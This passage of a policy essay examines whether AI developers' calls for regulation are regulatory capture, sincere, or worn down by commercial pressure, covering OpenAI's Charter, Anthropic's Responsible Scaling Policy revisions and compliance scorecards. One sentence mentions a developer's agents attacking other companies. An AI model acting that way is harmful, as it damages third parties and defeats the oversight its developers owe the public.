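Anthropic denies that it is seeking regulatory capture. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reports. Amodei also rebutted the accusation, and Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and an early funder of OpenAI, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Anthropic's most substantial reply is that the legislation it has supported exempts smaller developers. A law that does not apply to start-ups cannot drive them out of business through compliance costs.

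This reply is good when a law passes, but it may weaken over time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that a threshold fixed at today's frontier will eventually cover many ordinary models. He expects the cost of any given capability to fall about tenfold within roughly 12 months. Suppose a law covers every model as capable as one that now costs $100 million to train. At Ball's rate, a company could build such a model for $10 million a year later and $1 million a year after that, and many small companies would then have to comply.

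How soon a law comes to cover small companies depends on how it defines its threshold. A threshold based on computing power would draw them in more slowly, because better algorithms do not make the same amount of computing cheaper. One based on a company's revenue would mostly keep them out. Ball would regulate companies rather than models, which also makes it easier to cover everything a large developer does internally. An exemption is therefore better evidence of good faith if it keeps protecting small firms as the technology gets cheaper.

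The regulator might also expand its role. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* argues that an agency set up to prevent catastrophes from frontier models would face political pressure to deal with other problems, and could gradually come to regulate everyday uses of AI. An exemption for start-ups in the original law might not protect them from this broader regulation. This argument is a prediction about incentives, though, and a legislature could limit the agency's powers in the statute.

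### Do compliance costs matter beside training costs?

A $10 million audit adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $20 million project to adapt an open model. The rules would therefore do little to protect Anthropic from Google or Meta, but they could protect it from smaller firms if the exemptions failed.

Delay may cost more than the audit. A start-up with no product yet that spends $5 million a month would spend $15 million while it waited three months for a regulator to approve its first model. An established developer could keep selling its previous model during the wait. If approval covers small developers, Sacks's complaint about queues is therefore stronger than the complaint about audit fees. Sacks's complaint does not apply to the wait that Amodei has proposed before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, because that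 wait would mostly slow down the leading companies.

Some rules could also exclude even a rich competitor. Ball notes that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that anyone with the trained parameters can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. If a law required monitoring, Anthropic could comply by hiring staff, but a company that published its models might be unable to comply. According to Townhall, Meta has the most to lose from federal approval for this sort of reason, even though it made over $60 billion in profit in 2025. The strict-rules version is convincing on this point, since a closed developer would benefit from such a law. The law could still be right. If monitoring prevents serious attacks, the inability to monitor is a real disadvantage of open models, and the exemption Google sought from the EU would favour open developers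 just as the law would favour closed ones.

### Accusations of capture as a lobbying tool

People who oppose a rule can gain by calling it regulatory capture. Most voters distrust large companies, and the accusation directs that distrust at the rule, even when the accuser also has money at stake. This tactic is sometimes called "reverse regulatory capture". If it defeats a rule the public needed, the result can itself be regulatory capture.

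There are good reasons to suspect this in AI policy. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks, who made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, was a government official when he accused Anthropic. Merchant reports that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in twenty AI start-ups by late 2024. The firm also took part in a $415 million funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open models. The firm's founders, who have also spent heavily on elections, have at least as clear a financial interest in light rules as Anthropic has in strict ones.

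But an accuser with a financial interest can still be right. If it is fair to discount Anthropic's proposals because Anthropic might profit, it is fair to discount Sacks's objections just as much, which leaves only the merits of the proposals to debate.

Sacks also offers an alternative. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down on their own, since in his view they were the frontier, and to stop asking for an antitrust exemption or an approval process. He thought product liability and customers would discipline them well enough, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The article also notes that the EU will hold makers of standalone software strictly liable from 9 December 2026.

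Liability probably makes companies more careful, and unlike a fixed audit fee, it does not burden a harmless start-up. But it deters companies only up to the amount they can pay. Amodei fears an attack that would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a company that would go bankrupt after the first $50 billion has no financial reason to worry about the rest. If only two companies slowed down, they could also lose their lead to Google or xAI.

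### Telling sincere proposals from self-interested ones

A rule can attract both sincere and selfish supporters, so support alone does not reveal motives. During Prohibition, Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted one because it created their market.

An action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be more likely to take it than a selfish one. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or selfish. If both kinds of company would ask for mandatory testing, a request for it should not change the observer's estimate. Now suppose that 80% of sincere companies would support exempting small rivals, and that 40% of selfish ones would too, perhaps to win votes. If the developer supports an exemption, the observer should raise the probability that it is sincere to two-thirds. The percentages are invented, but the example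 shows why supporting an exemption is some evidence of sincerity but far from proof.

What people said before they had much to gain also helps show their motives. In January 2020, Clark and Hadfield argued in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that governments needed new tools to regulate how companies build and use AI. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI, and Anthropic did not begin until more than a year later, so he evidently did not invent his interest in regulation to protect Anthropic's market share. Altman's 2015 warning is less clear evidence, because three months later he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk and wrote that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first.

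Whom a proposal binds also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts its technology for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both of them, and then the developer chooses how safe and how capable to make its model. The paper finds that a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, plausibly because the developer does less when it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance compared with no regulation. A developer that wants to regulate only the uses of AI is therefore asking for the duties to fall on others. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 do put duties on Anthropic, but a developer that asks for duties on itself may be sincere and still expect to benefit.

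A company may also want something in return. Ball proposes that developers who accept certification should get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. If a developer campaigned for that exchange, a legislator should ask whether the benefits of certification were enough to justify the reduced liability. Amodei's wish for government help with antitrust law is easier to justify. Ball, who was not writing for a developer, also thinks that competitors who share safety information risk breaking that law unless a third party mediates. But an agreement to slow down is still an agreement to limit competition, and it might leave customers with higher prices or worse products.

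Finally, a company can ask for one thing in public and another in private. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks accused him of ignoring "what his own lobbyists have been pushing for". If Anthropic's lobbyists have tried to weaken the duties Amodei recommends, their requests are better evidence of what the company wants than his essays are.

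## The case that commercial pressure wears commitments down

A founder can sincerely promise to put safety first and still break the promise later. Frontier models cost more to build every year, and the people who supply the money, labour and computing power expect a return. A company may therefore make promises when they are easy to keep, then grow until keeping them would mean losing funding, staff or computing power it cannot do without.

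The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) called one version of this process "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. Their model is about public companies in general, but it helps show when a well-meaning owner gives in to commercial pressure.

### When a sincere owner gives in

In the model, a company can be clean or dirty. Suppose it makes $100 million if it is clean. If it is dirty, it makes $150 million but does $60 million of damage to other people. Let λ be the weight an owner gives to that damage, from 0 for someone who cares only about profit to 1 for someone who counts it in full. The owner chooses to be clean only if

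λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage

The right-hand side is 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, so an owner with a λ of 0.9 stays clean. If the dirty profit rises to $157 million, the right-hand side becomes 0.95 and the same owner chooses to be dirty, although her values have not changed.

For an AI developer, being clean might mean holding back a profitable model until it is safe, but more profitable models may also be more dangerous. If the damage in the example doubled to $120 million, the right-hand side would fall to 0.475 and the owner would stay clean. A rising cost therefore leads the owner to break a promise only if it rises faster than the harm the owner thinks the promise prevents.

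Drift can also happen when most shareholders would rather stay clean. Suppose a company would earn $100 million if clean and $150 million if dirty, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 million for it while it is clean, planning to make it dirty. Each small shareholder knows that his own shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so he feels little responsibility for it. He may also get a lower price later if he refuses and the bid succeeds, so he sells, and the other shareholders do the same. Directors who expect this may make the company dirty themselves to keep control of it. Nobody has the same incentive to clean up a dirty company, because the buyer would pay $150 million for a business that then earned $100 million.

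Hart and Zingales think takeovers are less of a danger in the US than they used to be, because court decisions and company defences now restrict them. They still expect some drift because many directors believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximise the share price.

### Superstakeholders

Founders who fear drift from their company's mission usually respond by limiting shareholders' power, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review (2025), argues that the main threat to a young AI company's mission comes instead from "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who hold a large claim on the company's future profits and also provide something it cannot operate without.

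A start-up creates superstakeholders when it offers equity, a share in the profits it hopes to make, to get the skilled researchers and enormous amounts of computing power it needs. Both are scarce and expensive. The start-up earns too little to pay for them fully in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to a company with such uncertain prospects.

Equity makes people more willing to take risks. Suppose a strategy has an even chance of tripling a company's value or bankrupting it. An employee who receives only a salary gains little from the first outcome and loses her job in the second, so she would prefer a safer one. If she also holds $2 million in shares, the strategy raises their expected value to $3 million. She can probably find another job quickly if the company fails, because AI researchers are in high demand.

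Superstakeholders also have more power than ordinary shareholders. Employees can leave together, and a cloud provider can stop supplying computing power. Altman told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to its servers. OpenAI's staff also had a lot of money at stake. Their February 2024 share sale valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

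The chapter uses this to explain why OpenAI's nonprofit board had to take Altman back within days of firing him in November 2023, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. It admits that the explanation is speculative. Many employees may have threatened to leave simply because they thought the board had made a mistake.

Staff don't always push for profit. Isabelle Ferreras quotes an open letter in which AI company employees said that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that unusual governance structures could not change this. They also wanted freedom to voice their concerns in public. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on such people, because it assumes that companies must act carefully to attract good recruits. Staff may favor caution when they choose an employer and profit once they own its shares.

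### Anthropic's suppliers and staff after its listing

Anthropic was still private when the chapter appeared. It went public in November 2026, and some details of the offering fit the superstakeholder argument well. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Their shares carry no general voting rights, but Anthropic still needs Amazon's computers and has agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from it by April 2036.

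Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a competitor, about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available, Hindustan Times reports. At that rate, six weeks' rent is more than $4 billion. If training were delayed, Anthropic could still get some value from the computers by using them to serve customers, but it would have to pay whether or not it had a new model to sell. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that most of the company's revenue depends on customers' use of its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A slowdown in sales would therefore quickly hurt the company's finances.

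Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so the payments due within 12 months would use up all of it. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and thezvi points out that it had spent very little of the money it had raised. It can afford an expensive promise now, but will come under pressure later if revenue stops growing before the purchase and lease commitments end.

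The listing could make staff more or less willing to object to broken promises. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Employees who have already sold enough shares to be rich can more easily resign over a broken promise, but those still waiting to sell have a reason to want good news until they can.

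### Paying people to keep the mission

The Harvard chapter considers two ways to make superstakeholders care about safety. The first is to tie their equity to it. Employees would receive more shares after, say, three years if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not. Companies already tie executives' pay to goals such as cutting carbon emissions.

Somebody would have to measure safety, and whoever did would have a lot of power over everyone's pay. A board whose own commitment to safety had weakened could not measure it reliably, so the chapter recommends an outside evaluator, such as the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. A three-year pay scheme would also end too soon to penalize a researcher whose work contributes to a disaster in ten years, though it could penalize a company for a biased product. Few recruits would accept a longer scheme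 that paid them only after the danger had passed.

The second remedy is to raise money through unusual kinds of debt, then pay staff and suppliers in cash. A company would not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is cheap debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission, shrinking existing shareholders' stakes. With both, the people who might otherwise push the company to drift from its mission would lose money if it did.

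A fixed penalty deters less as a company grows. Suppose a company worth $100 billion issues $10 billion of the bonds. Breaking its promises would cost it a tenth of its value, which is a serious deterrent. If it grows to $1.5 trillion, the same repayment is less than 1% of its value. Debt that converts into a fixed percentage of the company would work better, because the penalty would grow with the business. But the chapter doubts that enough investors would buy either kind, since they would have to accept lower returns for the sake of the mission, and commitments of $895 billion strengthen that doubt.

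The chapter concludes that people who think AI is seriously dangerous should not rely on private arrangements to control it. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar, came to a similar conclusion after OpenAI's board dispute. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his view that good governance could help for a while but could not replace public regulation of catastrophic risk in the long term.

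### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Competition could weaken commitments across the industry even if no individual company drifted from its own. The Nonlinear Library's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an audio version of an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the need for profit increasingly makes developers' internal safety efforts ineffective.

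According to this argument, only large technology companies and a few very rich investors can pay for the computing power AI developers need. They have little reason to fund a developer that might refuse to release a model for ethical reasons when they could fund one that would release it. The careful developer runs short of money and falls behind. As this repeats, the companies left at the frontier are those that act like profit-maximisers, whatever their founders believe.

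The essay recommends that outsiders expect less from a developer's internal governance and examine its policy work more closely, as they would any other company's lobbying. A policy team can be honest and still serve the business, because the company decides which proposals to fund and employees learn which subjects annoy their managers. The case for suspicion is weaker for technical safety research, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product.

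Hart and Zingales give a reason to doubt that competition always drives out good behaviour. Suppose a dirty company can make a product for $6 and a clean one for $8. At a price of $10, staying clean costs the owners $2 a unit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean company cannot make a profit, so its owners must either close it or turn dirty and earn $1 a unit. Refusing to turn dirty now costs them only $1 a unit, so they are more likely to refuse. But refusing means leaving the market, which does little for safety at the frontier.

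Anthropic's share sale is better evidence against the selection argument. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Investors still bought more shares than it had first planned to sell, at a higher price than it had first proposed. A company can evidently raise $81.3 billion without promising to maximize profit, and may only have to look profitable enough. But investors may have dismissed the warning as standard legal language, in which case the test will come when Anthropic gives up something they expected to receive.

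Competition may also make some kinds of caution much more damaging to a company than others. Thezvi reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this will find it very hard to be careful about recursive self-improvement, even if it can be careful about many other things.

### How drift differs from capture

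Unlike most accusations of regulatory capture, the drift argument does not assume that the companies are insincere. It applies equally to a founder who wanted strict rules, believed in her charter and regretted each exception to it. It also suggests that replacing a company's leaders with more honest ones may not fix the problem, because the new leaders would face the same investors, suppliers and staff.

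The two accounts also lead to different predictions. We would expect a company that never meant its promises to word them vaguely from the start and avoid any that would hurt its business, while a drifting company would make real promises, keep them when they had little effect on its business, and weaken them as they began to hurt it.

Commercial pressure depends on a company's ability to pay as well as on what a commitment costs. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If keeping a commitment caused a delay that cost one month's revenue, Anthropic would have lost about $280 million in 2025 and $3.7 billion in 2026, but its ability to pay grew too. Fixed financial commitments, close competition and a shortage of cash are better signs of pressure than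 the size of the loss.

A company can also drop a promise because it has learned that the promise was useless. Altman now says that OpenAI's worry over GPT-2 was misplaced, and he may be right. One way to tell learning from commercial pressure is to compare promises within the same company. Leaders who are simply learning should revise promises that cost the company little money about as often as expensive ones, so if the expensive ones nearly always go first, commercial pressure is the better explanation.

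### Cases in which a company paid

The hardest cases for the drift argument are those in which a developer accepted a large cost. Moran reports that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use, although a company that cared only about money would try hard to keep such a powerful customer happy. But Anthropic's revenue grew so quickly that year that the dispute cannot have threatened its survival. Some of its employees may also have wanted it to stand firm, in which case keeping to the principle would also have kept them happy.

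OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 and Anthropic's later delay of its next model are harder to reconcile with this argument, because both developers gave up time in a close race. But both delays are short, and the argument is about longer periods. A developer that has just seen its agents attack other companies also has commercial reasons to stop, including lawsuits and frightened customers. Still, these cases disprove the crude claim that a frontier developer will never slow down for safety.

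Supporters of the drift argument can describe almost any sacrifice by a developer as an investment in reputation. If they always do so, no evidence could count against the argument, so they should say in advance what evidence would.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A good test of that promise would come if, in a few years, Anthropic's growth had slowed, its computing bills were due and a rival had just released a better model. If Anthropic then kept its promise by holding back a finished model for six months, despite losing customers, that would be strong evidence against drift. If it could also still raise money and return to the frontier,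 that would seriously weaken the selection argument too. But if it kept its promise and fell permanently behind, its founders would have proved their sincerity while companies that had chosen differently led the field.

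## Do charters and safety frameworks bind the companies that publish them?

If leading by example works, companies should keep their written promises even when doing so is expensive, and competitors should copy them. Promises worded so loosely that they require little of the company would suggest self-interest. If companies make firm promises but weaken them as they become expensive to keep, that would suggest commercial pressure.

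### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter has four principles. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Under "long-term safety", it promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to use that research. "Technical leadership" meant staying at the cutting edge, and "cooperative orientation" meant working with other research and policy institutions.

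Most of these are aims, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had failed to pursue one. The stop-and-assist clause in the safety principle is more specific. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

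This is an extraordinary promise for a company to make, but it would be very hard to apply. The trigger is only an example, and OpenAI did not say who would estimate the chance. Presumably its own leaders would, and they would be deciding whether to give up their own business. They would also need to forecast AGI more precisely than anyone can. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of building AGI in the first year and, if it fails, the same chance in the second. Its chance of success within two years is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so OpenAI has to stop. If the yearly chance is 29%, the two-year chance is 49.6%, and OpenAI can carry on.

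OpenAI also did not explain how it would recognise a value-aligned project, or whether helping one would mean lending it staff and computers, merging with it or just sharing research. It did not cover a close race between several companies either. If OpenAI expects to build AGI at about the same time as Anthropic, it can say that Anthropic is not ahead and that the clause does not apply. The clause is therefore weakest in a close race, which is what OpenAI was worried about when it wrote it. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic has produced roughly this kind of race.

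Keeping the promise might be illegal, since competitors generally cannot legally agree to stop competing. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under US antitrust law, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said the company does not need an antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But those talks appear to be about cooperating on safety, which is easier to defend legally than one company leaving the market to help another.

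### The 2026 principles and the Charter's legal force

Altman named five principles in April 2026: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the stop-and-assist clause. The closest passage is under resilience, where he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is broader than the old clause in one way, because it could apply even if no rival is ahead. But it is a forecast, and OpenAI would decide whether such a period had arrived.

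OpenAI has also removed the statement that its primary duty is to humanity, although its mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Desmarais (*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, 2026) interprets the new text as a move away from AGI and towards distributing the technology widely.

Altman gave no reason for dropping the clause, even though he promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. There may be a good reason, since the clause made more sense when OpenAI was a small nonprofit that a single project might overtake than it did once several companies had similar models.

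OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, four months after Altman published the new principles. Neither document explains which one applies where they differ, so OpenAI could claim that the clause is still in force or that the new principles have replaced it, whichever was more convenient.

The Charter probably has little legal force of its own. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as the work of a private company. A rival that wanted OpenAI's help would struggle to sue for it, because OpenAI did not make the promise to anyone in particular and left the terms to later agreements. OpenAI gave the Charter some legal weight in 2019, when its investors agreed that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns. But that agreement mainly protects OpenAI from its investors if it keeps its promises, and doesn't give outsiders a way to enforce them.

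### Google's list of uses it would not pursue

In its 2018 AI Principles, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. This promise was clearer than OpenAI's commitment to serve humanity, and much easier for outsiders to check. Google removed the list in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

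According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Their managers may have changed their minds about national security, but the reversals also allowed the companies to sell to the military, a large customer.

A company can give up a general ban on military use and still keep a narrower one. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. The government labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Anthropic kept its promise, but OpenAI quickly took its place, so the refusal did not raise standards across the industry. OpenAI did lose some customers, who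 boycotted ChatGPT and switched to Claude.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer describes a dangerous capability, tests its models for it and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic (2026) calls these promises "if-then" commitments.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests its models' biological knowledge and looks for further evidence, such as results from laboratory trials. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic applies safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, special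 access for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures against theft of the model.

A good framework would also specify how much risk the developer will accept. Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a major attack, and estimates that a new model without safeguards would create a 1 in 500 chance. The safeguards would then have to reduce the risk by at least 95%. Outsiders could dispute the estimates, and they would notice if the company later changed the limit to 1 in 1,000. In practice, developers mostly use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" rather than numbers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave each of the twelve developers they studied a score below 25% for defining its risk tolerance.

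It is also hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies are more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

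A developer making a subjective judgement about its own model has a reason to be lenient. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research group GovAI, that crossing a threshold could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. A stricter framework can therefore make a company less willing to admit that its model is dangerous.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic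 harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in an ordinary commercial race. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

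Anthropic also relaxed some smaller requirements before it dropped the pledge. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late, and said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect, it decided that ASL-3 security did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by an employee mattered much less. That may well be right, but under the drift argument we would also expect a company to narrow a requirement just as it has to meet it.

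Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer included the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by the most capable state attackers, for example, became a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the highest security level it defines "currently not possible". An executive was blunter about competition, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

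In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises different things depending on its competitors:

- If it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety measures and delay until it has done so.
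- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of this applies if a careless competitor is close behind. In the earlier two-company example, Anthropic promises to be careful if its rival is careful, but makes no promise if its rival is fast. This is sensible for a company that expects to lose by being careful alone, and it may reassure a rival that also wants to be careful. But it leaves Anthropic with no duty to pause when the race is most dangerous.

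"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. A model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress would have to double in speed, probably because AI was doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the total speed must actually double. If AI doubles the speed of research while other sources of progress slow by half, overall progress is no faster and the model has not crossed the threshold. METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help therefore does not mean that Anthropic was close to having to delay.

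### Did Anthropic learn, or give in?

Anthropic revised several promises that were easy to keep, such as the testing interval, which is consistent with a company simply learning from experience. But in 2026 it kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already built at what it called reasonable cost, and gave up the promises that might have stopped it from training new models. Anthropic feared having to pause while less careful companies continued, but it dropped the pledge before facing that choice, and it acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

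That fits the drift argument quite well, but not the view that Anthropic never meant the pledge. A cynical company could have kept the pledge for its reputation and used the exception when it needed to. Anthropic instead made the change publicly and took criticism for it.

Anthropic also took on new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. It publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself on them, and by April 2026 it had met two. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, and the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors can now request a review. Staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic originally had to give the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but in July it reduced this requirement to at least 200 staff.

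Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception, or drop the pledge and explain why. The exception would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund favoured the third option as more honest, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

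I think their comparison should also consider that readers of the 2023 policy had no way to know its central promise would last only until it looked burdensome, and that they now have less reason to believe the replacement.

Their other criticism was that a company worried about collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's call for mandatory testing in November 2026 partly addresses it.

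The policy did influence other companies. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and says the policy pushed its own staff to develop better classifiers. Eleven other companies now have frameworks, and several governments require them. But companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

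### What the scorecards measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure compliance more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which studied the eight commitments that companies began making to the Biden administration in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

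The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure must be a mistake, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each, which limits the average to about 21%.

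A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that kept excellent security measures secret would also get zero. Some high scores are just as uninformative. Companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the questions about labelling them, and every company reported what its models could do, which helps to advertise them. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no record of what they would have done otherwise.

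Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying each other. This gap counts against Amodei's "race to the top", in which companies adopt their competitors' safety practices.

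Many of the low scores come from vague language. Developers often wrote that they "may consider" a pause, without saying who would decide. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and some had weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a poor document would do badly. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Vague wording can also help developers legally, now that California can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. That fine is small for Anthropic, which earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

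OpenAI's 83% and the median framework's 18% are compatible, because the White House commitments required little and so were easy to satisfy.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to grade companies' overall safety practices. In its summer 2026 index, Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The grades depend on the experts' opinions about good practice and do not certify that any particular model is safe.

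### What made developers stop in 2026

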